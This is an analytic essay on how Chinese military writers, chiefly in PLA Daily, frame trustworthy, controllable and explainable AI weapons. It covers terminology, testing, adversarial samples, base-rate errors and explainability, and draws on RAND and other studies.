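# Trustworthy, controllable and explainable military AI in Chinese writing

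## Who writes about trustworthy military AI in China, and in what words

Chinese officers and military scholars write a great deal about artificial intelligence (AI) in war. When they discuss what AI weapons should be like, they repeatedly call for them to be trustworthy (可信), controllable (可控) and explainable (可解释). Many of these writers serve in or work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. They publish mostly in Chinese, in the PLA's newspaper, in the journals of its academies and in university textbooks.

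PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) ("How command skill can meet the challenge of algorithms"), published in early December, grants that algorithms calculate fast, recognize patterns and handle masses of information, but argues that understanding a complex situation, judging values and bearing final responsibility remain human work. A month earlier, PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) ("Uncertainty in intelligentized command") had argued that uncertainty remains in command when AI is used, but spreads into every link of the chain, where commanders find it harder to see.

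### Intelligentization and the black box

Intelligentization (智能化) is the term China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses for building AI into weapons, command and support. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, describes it as the last of three stages in the PLA's modernization plan. The first stage, mechanization, brings the army's weapons up to the numbers and quality of other major militaries. The second, informatization, draws digital data from those weapons and connects them. By the third stage, the weapons produce so much data that people need AI to manage it, and AI can also automate some of the weapons' work and speed up decisions. In 2017, Xi Jinping, chair of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, called for faster intelligentization.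 The stated goal is a "world-class" military by the middle of the century.

Beyond this outline, "intelligentized" is used loosely. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, points out that the PLA has issued no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and considers the vagueness of the definitions deliberate. Individual authors therefore supply their own. Iida (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a survey of the Chinese debate from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, quotes two definitions from the same university. Li Shijiang and his co-authors define intelligentized war as war that rests mainly on AI technology. Li Minghai's definition is much longer and includes networked information systems, intelligent weapons, the methods that suit them, and seven domains of fighting from land to human cognition. The government's 2019 defence white paper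 was more cautious, describing war as moving quickly towards the informatized form, with intelligentized war only coming into view. So when an author demands that "intelligentized" systems be controllable, the reader still has to check which systems are meant, since they could be anything from warehouse software to a swarm of armed drones.

The demand for explanations has a more definite origin in the way engineers build most current AI. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer multiplies and adds in layers to turn an input, such as the pixels of an aerial photograph, into an output, such as a 94 per cent score for "tank". Engineers don't write the weights themselves, and training usually starts from random ones. The computer runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error in each answer, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce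 it. A large network has billions of weights, and an engineer who printed them all would not find a rule such as "it has tracks and a turret". Engineers call the network a black box (黑箱) because they can see the input, the output and all the arithmetic in between, but no reason for the output that a person could check.

Knowing a network's reasons matters most when conditions change. Suppose every tank in the training photographs stood on snow. The network could score perfectly by detecting snow, and testing it on more photographs of tanks on snow would never expose the fault. A commander who took the system to a desert would discover it, and an enemy might too. Testing measures how often a network is right on the cases somebody thought to test. Without some account of its reasons, it is hard to know how far those results apply to a battlefield.

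### The publications and their authority

PLA Daily (解放军报) began publication on 1 January 1956 and is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, according to USC Libraries' page *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily)*. Its website, China Military Online (中国军网), carries its articles. Besides news, the paper prints theory articles in columns such as "Military Forum" (军事论坛). In a typical one, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in how intelligentized war is perceived"), Zhang and Meng (2026) want machines to do the quantitative work of sorting battlefield data so that people can concentrate on strategic judgement.

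Wang and colleagues counted one or two PLA Daily articles a month between January 2024 and July 2025 on how AI could strengthen "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. The authors came from an air defence brigade, a provincial military district, the Academy of Military Science and both universities described below. Other state media often reprint such pieces. Guangming's website, for example, posted China Military Online's *着力构建智能作战生态* (2026) ("Building an intelligent combat ecosystem") on the day it appeared on page 11 of the newspaper. The reprinting is better evidence of what editors want the public to read, though Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the ideas are reaching the wider public.

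A signed theory article is its author's argument, which the editors found acceptable to print. It is not binding, although it can sound like an order or a regulation in English because the genre often uses "must" (必须) and "should" (应当). When Zeng and Zheng (2026) write in *以工程化思维推进算法转化应用* ("Using engineering thinking to put algorithms into service") that the military must make common technical standards its first project, they are urging a policy.

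Signed authors also contradict one another. Iida found some who described intelligentized war as a revolutionary break, while two authors from the Army Infantry Academy, writing in PLA Daily, called it the highest form of informatized war. He also cites the Japanese scholar Asano Ryo, who sees enthusiastic theorists on one side of this debate and reluctant practitioners on the other. The online versions of articles often don't show which kind of author wrote them. Zeng and Zheng's article, for example, lists their names but not their posts or units.

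Iida describes the Academy of Military Science (军事科学院) as the PLA's think tank. Bresnick adds that it was directed in recent reforms to combine emerging technologies with new operational concepts. Its journal, *China Military Science* (中国军事科学), publishes long articles on military theory for a professional readership. An article there deserves more weight on questions of doctrine than a newspaper column because the academy develops doctrine, though the article is still the work of its author.

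The National Defence University (国防大学) educates senior officers, and its most authoritative publication is a textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Science has published a book under the same title. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy texts, describes the university's version as an authoritative study reference for senior officers on military doctrine and strategy. War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* advises readers to distrust any Western analyst who prefers *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book by two Chinese colonels writing as individuals, to *The Science of Military Strategy*. Likewise, a textbook issued in the university's name carries more authority than an article by any of its professors, including the two Lis quoted above.

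The National University of Defense Technology (国防科技大学) trains and employs the PLA's engineers and scientists. Wang and colleagues reviewed its journal, along with 15 others, and the publications of its College of Intelligence Science. Such papers are good evidence of which methods researchers are trying out but poor evidence of policy, and Wang and colleagues warn that academic work may not match what PLA units do. Some of the university's scholars also write about ethics and strategy, subjects on which the engineers' technical expertise gives them no special authority.

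### The Chinese words

The syllable 可 (*ke*) works much like the English ending "-able", which makes the vocabulary look tidier in translation than it is.

| Chinese | Usual English | What the English can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 可信 (*kexin*) | trustworthy | Also means "credible", as of a threat or a piece of evidence |
| 可信赖 (*kexinlai*) | trustworthy, dependable | Closer to "fit to lean on"; English translations seldom keep it apart from 可信 |
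| 信任 (*xinren*) | trust | A person's attitude, which may exceed or fall short of what the system deserves |
| 可靠 (*kekao*) | reliable | Of a machine, that it works correctly; of a soldier, often that he is politically loyal |
| 鲁棒性 (*lubangxing*) | robustness | Borrowed from the sound of "robust"; performance that holds up under change or attack |
| 可解释 (*ke jieshi*) | explainable | Concerns why a system gave an output |
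| 可追溯 (*ke zhuisu*) | traceable | Concerns records from which people can reconstruct a decision |

Authors list these words together, but the items in a list may not all be different demands. Zeng and Zheng say military algorithms should be highly reliable, explainable, resistant to deception, resistant to interference and free of error. Resistance to deception and resistance to interference are both parts of robustness. Later they call for explainable algorithms so that people can trace and verify the reasoning. This combines explainability with traceability, which are different properties because a complete log of what a network did may contain no reason for it.

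自主 (*zizhu*) causes the worst confusion. It literally means "being one's own master", but it means autonomous when applied to a machine and self-reliant when applied to a country or an industry. Both senses appear in *走好中国特色人工智能创新发展之路* ("Taking the Chinese road of AI innovation"; Li, Li and Cheng 2026), a PLA Daily interview with Zhang Shuangxi of the Academy of Military Science. Zhang explains that today's intelligent systems can run the whole loop from sensing to deciding to acting 自主, without a person. He also recalls a time when China had no 自主 computing power, meaning none of its own. Zeng and Zheng want the military to 自主 develop intelligent algorithms. They mean that China should develop them itself, but a careless translation could suggest that the algorithms develop autonomously.

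The set phrase 自主可控 means domestic control of technology, or freedom from dependence on foreign chips, software and suppliers, although it can be misread as "autonomous and controllable". Kong, Chen and Sun (2026) write about both domestic and human control in another PLA Daily article, *把握军事智能体建设规律* ("Grasping the laws of building military agents"). They first list autonomy (自主性) as a defining feature of military agents, the AI-driven systems that can identify targets and plan actions independently. They then demand that core technology, including algorithm frameworks, chip design and basic software, be 自主可控. Near the end they want developers to build in several safety valves so that the agent's behaviour always stays within a controllable (可控) range. Only this last demand is about people controlling a weapon, since a weapon made entirely of Chinese parts could still run out of control.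 A search for 可控 will therefore overstate how much Chinese authors write about human control unless it excludes 自主可控.

安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety, protection against accidents, and security, protection against enemies, so a Chinese author can move from hackers to malfunctions without changing the word. Kong and colleagues use it for the protection of military data and again for the "safety valves" just mentioned. Translators have to choose each time. In the reference list of Wang and colleagues, 人工智能安全 is sensibly translated as "artificial intelligence security" in the title of a paper on cyber defence and "artificial intelligence safety" in the title of a civilian governance framework. The number of articles an English reader finds on "AI safety" therefore depends partly on translators' choices.

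### The limits of open texts

Chinese military publications have multiplied since the 1990s, but Mattis warned in *Observations on PLA Studies* (2015) that analysts could not take them at face value. The most obvious reason is secrecy. Bresnick, whose study is based on Chinese journal articles, notes that even authors inside the PLA may not know about its latest systems or may not be allowed to discuss them. The most candid work may circulate only in internal journals. Even for open journals, Wang and colleagues could get only the abstracts of some papers.

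Censors can remove a publication entirely, and authors who expect trouble leave things out beforehand. Bresnick still thinks deliberate deception is unlikely, because these authors write for Chinese colleagues in the same field. That argument is reasonable for technical journals but weaker for newspapers. Wang and colleagues observe that newspaper articles keep closer to the Party's positions and that editors may omit embarrassing weaknesses.

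Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred PLA articles from 2024 and early 2025 and found little about escalation or about AI that escapes human control. They could not tell whether PLA writers lacked interest in these topics, published on them only in restricted journals, or left them to civilians. In August 2026, Kong and colleagues put loss of control first among the risks of military AI agents in an article in the army's main newspaper. This suggests that the subject was not strictly taboo, though one article does not overturn the review's findings.

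Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so authors often phrase it as advice. Bresnick therefore treats a recommendation as evidence that its author sees a shortcoming. This rule is useful but too broad, because theory articles make recommendations as a matter of form. The verb sometimes shows whether a recommendation implies a shortcoming. When Kong and colleagues write that China should "persist in" (坚持) domestic control of core technology, they may be praising an existing policy. Zeng and Zheng's statement that the military "urgently needs" (亟需) realistic trials for its algorithms implies that it lacks them. They also say openly that most current tests take place under idealized conditions, with simple interference and too weak an opponent. PLA Daily evidently prints such criticism when it comes with a remedy.

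Authors can also raise an awkward subject by commenting on foreign armies, above all the American one. Wang and colleagues quote scholars at the National University of Defense Technology who warned in 2024 that AI-enabled autonomous weapons would make it easier for a certain "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. The scholars may have meant only that country. But their reasoning, that a state will fight more readily if it risks fewer of its own soldiers, applies to any state with such weapons. Iida cites PLA Daily authors who raised the same worry in 2018 and 2019 without singling out a country.

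## What it means for an intelligent weapon to be trustworthy

In their PLA Daily article of June 2026, Zeng and Zheng write that the military places five "rigid requirements" (刚性要求) on its algorithms: high reliability (高可靠), explainability (可解释), resistance to deception (抗欺骗), strong resistance to interference (强抗扰) and zero tolerance of error (零容错). A weapon is trustworthy when there are good grounds for relying on it, and these five qualities cover much of what an officer would want to know before relying on one. The word 可信 (trustworthy) doesn't appear in the article.

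Human control isn't one of the five requirements. Zeng and Zheng touch on it only when they ask developers to consider the "controllability of the task" (任务可控性) along with stability and adaptation to the environment. They don't mention civilians or the law of war. Their list is about whether a weapon works, so a weapon could meet all five requirements and still destroy a hospital that its commander had chosen as the target.

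### Reliability and robustness

Zeng and Zheng don't define their terms, and "reliable" is the one readers are most likely to interpret too broadly. Reliability means performing correctly and consistently under the conditions the designers had in mind, while robustness (鲁棒性) means continuing to perform correctly when those conditions change or an enemy interferes. A drone's camera system that consistently finds 95 of every 100 trucks in clear daylight is reliable in those conditions, but it isn't robust if it finds only 50 in fog. A heat sensor that finds 70 of every 100 by day, by night and in fog is more robust, though nobody would call it highly reliable.

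Reliability and robustness need different tests. Testers measure reliability by repeating the same conditions many times and counting the failures, and robustness by changing the conditions and seeing how quickly performance falls. A laboratory with a fixed set of test photographs can test reliability extensively but can do almost no robustness testing.

When Chinese authors call soldiers 可靠 ("reliable"), they often mean politically loyal, so the word could carry the same meaning when applied to algorithms. Wang and colleagues found no PLA journal article or report specifically about "politically reliable" AI, and suggest that military authors may take political reliability for granted. Civilian authorities, however, penalize AI-generated content that defames the PLA. In Zeng and Zheng's article, at least, 可靠 clearly has a technical meaning.

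An enemy can attack a system's robustness through interference or deception. Interference drowns out or distorts the signal, as when an enemy jams a radar with noise. Deception supplies a false signal that looks genuine, such as an inflatable tank or a forged radar echo. Operators can often tell that a radar is being jammed, but a good decoy registers as a normal detection, so nothing warns them.

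Neural networks are open to their own form of deception, the adversarial sample (对抗样本), an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. A very simple recogniser might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, positive or negative, of about 0.1 in size and add up the results, with a high total meaning "tank". An enemy who knows the weights could change every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), always in the direction that lowers the total. A person would hardly notice, but the total would fall by 10. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the total by about 0.1, so a network can withstand noise and still be easy to fool. Real networks are more complicated but have the same kind of weakness, although an enemy in the field has to work with paint and netting instead of individual pixels.

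Zeng and Zheng's remedy is to train algorithms specifically on battlefield adversarial samples. Developers alter inputs, label them correctly and add them to the training data, so that the network learns to disregard the alterations. This helps against the tricks the developers thought of, but an enemy who expects such training will look for others, so certifying a system's resistance to deception once isn't enough.

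Chinese authors take different views of neural networks. Wu Zhijian's *人工智能擦亮"千里眼"* ("AI sharpens the thousand-mile eye"), which PLA Daily published in November 2026, presents them as a solution to interference and false targets in radar. Traditional radar processing uses a few signal features, such as frequency, amplitude and phase, and its defences against jamming often depend on settings chosen in advance. Wu explains that a neural network can detect much subtler features of an echo and adjust the radar's settings as the jamming changes. Several scholars in Bresnick's study, however, regard neural networks as a source of vulnerability because adversarial samples can deceive them. Both views may be right, since a network may cope with ordinary jamming far better than older methods while giving the enemy a new way to deceive it.

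Explainability belongs on the list because it can expose faults that tests miss, like the tank recogniser's reliance on snow.

### Can zero error be a requirement?

By 零容错 ("zero fault tolerance"), Zeng and Zheng evidently mean that the military cannot tolerate errors by its algorithms. If they mean this literally, no recogniser that learns from examples can meet that standard. The phrase is also awkward, because in engineering 容错 is the ability of a system to keep working after one of its parts fails, and a weapon without it would be a bad one.

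A target recogniser can raise false alarms or miss real targets, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. It gives each object a score and reports a target when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by its designers. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed targets. A recogniser that never reports anything raises no false alarms. "Zero error" is therefore incomplete as an instruction unless it specifies which error matters more, and the answer differs between a missile defence battery and a drone over a town.

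Nobody could prove compliance by testing, either. A weapon that errs once in every 100 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake, so 300 flawless trials are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Testers would need about 30,000 flawless trials to show with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000. Even those results would hold only for conditions like the ones in the trials. Some of the Chinese experts whom Bresnick read say that future wars are too complex and uncertain for anyone to test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, and that a full evaluation is therefore impossible.

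For some military software, it isn't clear what counts as an error. Zhang and Meng want commanders in intelligentized war to have machines list the possible plans and estimate the odds and drawbacks of each, and then to choose the most adaptable plan instead of looking for the one best plan. They also want commanders to think about the enemy in probabilities. If a system gives an attack from the north a 70 per cent chance and the enemy attacks from the south, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. Judging the system would require collecting many of its forecasts and checking whether the events it rated at 70 per cent happened about seven times in ten. A commander can use such a tool well if its error rate is known, but a requirement that it make no errors doesn't give its developers a standard they can work towards.

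The rest of Zeng and Zheng's article also counts against the literal reading. They warn developers not to chase extreme laboratory scores. They want a cycle in which researchers correct problems found on the battlefield, which assumes that some faults will get that far. Their comments on testing suggest a more modest rule, that nobody should take a hidden danger into battle if extreme testing beforehand could have revealed it. That rule is workable because an inspector can check whether the tests took place and whether someone fixed the faults they exposed. But it applies to the people who develop and approve the weapon, while the other four requirements are properties of the algorithm.

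A military could also treat a few errors as intolerable, such as firing on its own headquarters, and block them with fixed limits outside the neural network. This would be the most defensible form of zero tolerance, but Zeng and Zheng don't distinguish such errors from others.

### From the laboratory to the exercise ground

Zeng and Zheng complain that algorithms achieve excellent scores in the laboratory but adapt poorly, become less stable and are vulnerable to interference on a real exercise ground. They call this 水土不服, the Chinese expression for a traveller falling ill from unfamiliar water and soil. They trace the problem to a difference in thinking between researchers, who pursue technical scores under ideal conditions, and engineers, who care about whether something fits with the rest of the system, works within real limits, stays dependable and can keep improving.

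Zeng and Zheng also identify more specific causes. Different platforms use different data formats, communication protocols and equipment interfaces, so an algorithm that works well alone may be impossible to integrate into a weapon. They call for common standards, which would let the military develop an algorithm once and use it on any platform. Computing power is also limited, so they propose running large models in the rear to analyze the overall situation and small ones on equipment at the front, where responses must be immediate.

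They recommend three standard techniques for making a small model from a large one. In distillation, developers train a small network to imitate the answers of a large one. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little. All three save time and memory but usually reduce accuracy. The army also ends up using a different network from the one tested in the laboratory, and it may fail on different cases.

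The diagnosis is reasonable, but it puts too much weight on attitudes. Even a researcher with an engineer's outlook needs examples of the conditions in which the weapon will be used, and the PLA has few. The writers Bresnick cites point out that China hasn't fought a war for more than four decades. Some of its military data comes from exercises that lack the scale and intensity of combat. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy add that some of the military's records exist only on paper. A war wouldn't solve the problem at once either, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to establish afterwards what a sensor had detected. A recognition system can't learn from an example without a reliable label.

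More recent technical papers describe the same shortage in particular settings. Wang and colleagues cite one on underwater operations, where sensors are limited and few data sets exist, and another on complex air combat. PLA researchers propose collecting more data, standardizing measurements, generating artificial data, and designing algorithms that learn from small samples. Artificial data is the most appealing of these because a computer can produce any amount of it, but simulated pictures of camouflaged missile launchers, for example, show only the kinds of camouflage that the simulator's programmers already knew.

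### The four checks

Zeng and Zheng propose replacing tests they consider too easy with a series of four checks: simulation (仿真推演), trial use in exercises (演训试用), extreme confrontation (极限对抗) and verification on real equipment (实装校验). They do not describe the checks, but ordinary engineering practice suggests what each could contribute. Simulation lets developers run thousands of engagements cheaply and find the obvious failures. Exercises expose the algorithm to real sensors, real weather and soldiers' mistakes. In extreme confrontation, an opponent deliberately tries to make the algorithm fail. Verification on real equipment can confirm that the version inside the weapon behaves like the version that passed the earlier checks, which is especially important if developers have shrunk the network in between.

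The paper calls for testers to routinely include difficult electromagnetic environments, bad weather and rough terrain, and to deliberately cut communications, cause equipment faults and use camouflage. It also calls for evaluators to stop judging an algorithm by a single fixed score and instead assess how useful and dependable it is against an opponent.

This would be a clear improvement on a laboratory score. But the article sets no pass marks and doesn't specify who would judge the results, who would play the enemy, or how freely that enemy could act. The choice of enemy matters because a team that knows an algorithm's developers, and perhaps depends on them, may not attack it as a real enemy would. Some writers in Bresnick's study add that testers have to examine a weapon both alone and as part of a larger system. A drone that passes every test by itself may behave differently in a swarm.

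Keeping a weapon trustworthy after it passes the checks is harder. Zeng and Zheng want algorithms to keep improving in service, with fewer approvals and shorter procedures for routine work such as adapting an algorithm to a new setting or fine-tuning its performance. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so an adjustment that helps it recognise vehicles in the desert may make it slightly worse in a forest, and nobody will know without testing it there again. Putting every update through all four checks would be slow, but if updates skip them, the certificate will soon no longer match the weapon in use. Zeng and Zheng don't specify which changes should trigger a new round of testing. Automatically rerunning a large stock of old test cases after each update would partly address the problem.

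The difficulty is worse for the radars Wu looks forward to, which would train while fighting, learning from each new echo and each new form of jamming. No inspector could check an update before the radar used it. These radars would also have to learn from battle data, which other Chinese experts consider the hardest to label. An enemy could try to mislead them, for instance by making a certain kind of jamming appear harmless for several days before an attack. Such a radar may well be more robust than one with fixed settings, but it would be harder to show that it was reliable, since its behaviour might change from day to day.

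### A high score and mostly wrong alarms

A weapon's recogniser can score well in tests and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags, as an example with invented numbers shows. The recogniser searches an area containing 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military. It finds 95 per cent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The table gives averages over many such searches, which is why some counts end in a half.

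| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Not military | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The system flags about 59 objects, of which 9.5 are military. Only about 16 per cent of its flags are therefore right, although it classifies 95 per cent of all objects correctly. The cause is the base rate, the share of objects that are military. Civilian objects are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the few military ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in any case, since a recogniser that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent of the objects correctly.

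A laboratory can easily miss this. To get plenty of examples of both kinds, it might test the same recogniser on 500 military and 500 civilian objects. The recogniser would flag 475 military objects and 25 civilian ones, so 95 per cent of its flags would be right. For the same share of its flags to be right in the field, where only one object in 100 is military, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, or one civilian object in 2,000.

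A second sensor helps if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If the weapon accepts a target only when two equally good sensors agree, the share of correct flags rises to about 78 per cent, but the system misses about one real target in ten instead of one in twenty. Sensors that share a weakness don't fail independently, and a decoy with the right shape and heat may fool both. The enemy can also use decoys to change the base rate. If it sets out 50, and the single recogniser flags them as often as it flags real vehicles, the number of flags rises to about 106, and only 9 per cent are correct.

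Whether the recogniser in this example is trustworthy depends on how it is used. An analyst who would otherwise have to study 1,000 objects can look at 59 and will usually find nine or ten real targets among them. This is valuable as long as the analyst checks each one and doesn't start accepting whatever the machine flags. If a weapon attacks every flagged object, about 50 of its 59 attacks will hit something that isn't military. Some of the writers Bresnick reviews worry about a similar problem at sea, where it can be hard to tell military from civilian ships in crowded waters because nearly everything a sensor detects may be a merchant ship or a fishing boat.

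Zeng and Zheng don't discuss base rates, but the example supports their objection to fixed scores. It also shows that a realistic test needs a realistic number of harmless objects as well as realistic interference.

### The worries of 2020 to 2022

Chinese experts had doubts about military AI well before 2026. The best baseline is Bresnick's review of 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on AI and war, which concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles to developing or using military AI. Authors from the PLA or its universities and academies wrote 20 of these. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 give no affiliation or come from elsewhere, such as companies without clear military links. Publishers belonging to the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the state put out more than three-quarters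 of the 59. The most common author affiliation is the National University of Defense Technology.

Bresnick arranges their concerns about trustworthiness under six headings. The table compares these with the five requirements of 2026.

| Bresnick's heading | Examples he lists | One of the concerns | Closest requirement in Zeng and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 8 | Poorly explainable algorithms are a risk in nuclear command or early warning | Explainability |
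| Controllability | 2 | People may be unable to control AI completely | None |
| Reliability | 3 | Unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely | High reliability |
| Robustness and security | 2 | Adversarial samples can deceive neural networks | Resistance to deception and to interference |
| Predictability | 4 | Unpredictable systems will cause more accidents and mistakes | None |
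| Bias | 1 | Image recognition is prone to bias | None |

The numbers count the examples in Bresnick's table, and they don't show how many of the 59 articles share each concern. Still, most of the 2026 list had already appeared by 2022. The exception is zero tolerance of error, which has no counterpart in the earlier table. Predictability has dropped out, which is a loss. A system is predictable if people can foresee what it will do. This differs from explainability because a soldier with long experience of a machine may be able to predict its behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. Predictability may be the more useful quality for a unit moving alongside an armed robot.

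The earlier authors also had broader motives. They feared that untrustworthy systems would kill civilians, fire on friendly troops, or start and escalate wars. Some thought that AI of the time could not tell combatants from non-combatants. They also expected untrustworthy systems to fight badly, partly because soldiers who don't trust a system will use it poorly or not at all. Zeng and Zheng raise only this last concern, about fighting well. This doesn't show that Chinese officers stopped caring about the rest, since there is less reason to discuss escalation in a short newspaper article on engineering than in a journal article on strategy.

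Bresnick's findings also depend on how he selected articles. He searched for titles or abstracts that combine AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which will turn up many authors who worry about escalation. Wang and colleagues, who found little about escalation in PLA writing from 2024 and 2025, drew mostly on technical journals such as *Control Theory and Applications*. The two studies sampled different groups of authors, and fewer than half of the articles on obstacles in Bresnick's study have authors whom he identifies with the PLA. The difference between their findings therefore doesn't show that the PLA lost interest in escalation.

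### What later writing adds

The articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed add problems that the spread of generative AI has made more pressing. PLA researchers now worry about hallucinations, the false statements that a language model produces as fluently as true ones. They also worry that an enemy could mislead AI systems with fake signals, maps and videos. Some scholars expect AI to make mistakes that no person would make, and that users will overlook because they are hard to imagine. This also makes testing harder, because a tester who thinks up situations that would confuse a human soldier may never try one that would confuse the machine.

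Other authors in the same review discuss threats beyond the algorithm, including hidden backdoors, malicious code, and attacks on the computing centres and power plants that AI depends on. On this view, a recognition system that made no errors would still be untrustworthy if an enemy could cut off its power. Scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a framework for rating how vulnerable different AI systems are.

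Much of this writing concerns systems that may not exist yet. Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, education and simulated training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or to let several machines fight together. So for the most demanding uses, Chinese authors are largely writing specifications in advance, with little published experience of how such systems fail.

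PLA Daily's articles of late 2026 place some of the blame on the army using the algorithm, not just on the algorithm. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Racing to lead in intelligentization"), published in November, Zhang Xicheng agrees with Zeng and Zheng that weapons kept in laboratories and on display stands, untested against an opponent, won't become real combat capability. But he also criticizes units that receive new equipment and keep planning by old habits. He writes that even advanced equipment amounts to scattered "technological ornaments" (科技摆件) where data doesn't flow and trained people are lacking. A month earlier, PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms") made a similar point from history, arguing that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command, not technology alone.

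This makes any failed exercise harder to interpret. If a recogniser performs badly in the field, the network may be at fault, the data link may have delivered pictures late, or the crew may have pointed the recogniser at the wrong valley. Zeng and Zheng's checks would reveal the failure but might not show its cause. The cause matters because only a fault in the network calls for a better algorithm.

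In *把握好智能化联合作战筹划中的辩证关系* ("Handling the dialectical relations in intelligentized joint planning"), an October 2026 PLA Daily article, Yang Lan argues that the military should define the limits of what intelligent systems do. Machines would sift battlefield data, run through possible plans, compile statistics and warn of risks. People would set the goals, approve the final plan and take the major risks, using the machines' output as a reference. This makes trustworthiness easier to achieve, because each system has to be trustworthy only for its own limited task.

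Yang's account is weakest where it counts sifting information among the basic, routine jobs. If a filter discards the only report of an enemy column, it has made no decision in Yang's sense, and the commander keeps full authority over the plan but will approve it without knowing that the column exists. A machine that only sorts information for people may therefore need to be nearly as reliable and robust as one that chooses targets.

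## What it means for a weapon's decisions to be explainable

Zeng and Zheng come closer to defining explainability than they do to defining any of their other four requirements. They want developers to make an algorithm's internal decision logic clear (明晰内在决策逻辑), so that people can trace and check (可追溯、可核查) its reasoning.

Suppose an air-defence system rates an approaching aircraft as hostile and recommends firing at it. If the logic is clear, an officer can see which readings the rating is based on, such as the radar echo and the speed. Tracing the logic means following the steps from those readings to the recommendation. An officer can do this without noticing that the reasoning is bad, so checking it also requires finding out whether the echo was real and whether such an echo, at that speed, is good evidence of an attack.

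The definition doesn't specify who has to find the logic clear, or how deep the explanation must go. *Quality Attributes and Practices of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Li Gongyuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a civilian review from Nanjing University, is more precise about depth. It separates explainable behaviour from explainable inner structure. A system's behaviour is explainable if people can understand the purpose, inputs and outputs of the whole system and of each step. Its inner structure is explainable if they can understand the process behind a particular decision. The review also distinguishes explainability from transparency, which requires only that people can observe the inner structure, not that they understand it. By this definition, a neural network whose owner publishes every weight is transparent but still a black box. Zeng and Zheng's "internal decision logic"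 requires an explainable inner structure, which is harder to achieve in a neural network than explainable behaviour.

### Four people who need an explanation

At least four people might ask why the system rated the aircraft as hostile, and they need different answers.

| Person | Question | Useful explanation | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the network make this kind of mistake? | Patterns across thousands of cases, down to single layers and inputs | Weeks |
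| Tester | Will its correct answers survive a change of conditions? | The features it relies on, so that the tester can vary them | Days or weeks |
| Commander before a strike | Should I act on this recommendation? | The main evidence, the likeliest alternative, and something to check independently | Seconds to hours |
| Investigator after a strike | What happened, and why? | The original inputs, the software version, the output, and what the screen showed | Months |

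*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes AI as opaque when it is unclear "how or why" it reaches certain decisions. A developer mostly wants to know how the network turned the inputs into a score, and can use a diagram that others might not understand. A commander wants to know why the system classified an aircraft as an attacker and not, for instance, as a decoy meant to draw fire.

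An investigator depends on records that someone chose to keep beforehand. Li Gongyuan and colleagues include reproducibility among the qualities of a trustworthy system and suggest measuring it as the probability that the system gives the same result when rerun on the same data, with the same parameters, under the same conditions. An investigator who can rerun a decision can change one input at a time and see how the result changes. Investigators couldn't do this with a radar that keeps learning in combat, like the ones Wu Zhijian looks forward to, unless it saved a copy of its weights at the moment of firing.

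Chinese engineers usually intend their explanations for people who must make decisions during battle. *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to help a pilot understand the drones flying alongside. *Optimizing air and missile defense strategies with explainable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Liu, Yang and Huang, 2025) is intended for staff officers. But both papers use methods that engineers developed to examine models without time pressure, and a method that suits a developer may not give a pilot anything to act on.

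### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to get an explanation is to use a model that a person can read. Many of the Chinese papers are about judging what an enemy aircraft intends to do. *KGTLIR* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024), from the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, distinguishes seven intentions, including attack, feint, reconnaissance and retreat, using 12 features such as altitude, speed, heading and whether the radar is on. According to the paper, a fighter in aerial combat generally flies at 735 to 1,470 kilometres an hour, at 1,000 to 6,000 metres, with its air-to-air radar on. A programmer could turn this into a rule that classifies any aircraft meeting all three conditions as engaged in combat. An officer could read the rule, see which conditions an aircraft had met, and object.

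Such rules fail easily. By the same paper's figures, an aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour could be a fighter in combat, a bomber, a transport or an early warning plane. An enemy who learns the rule can evade it by flying at 6,500 metres. Cao and colleagues list other problems with older methods. Expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, need knowledge that is hard to collect. Template methods compare an aircraft with stored patterns that somebody has to keep up to date. Bayesian networks, which link events by probabilities, adapt poorly when the battlefield changes.

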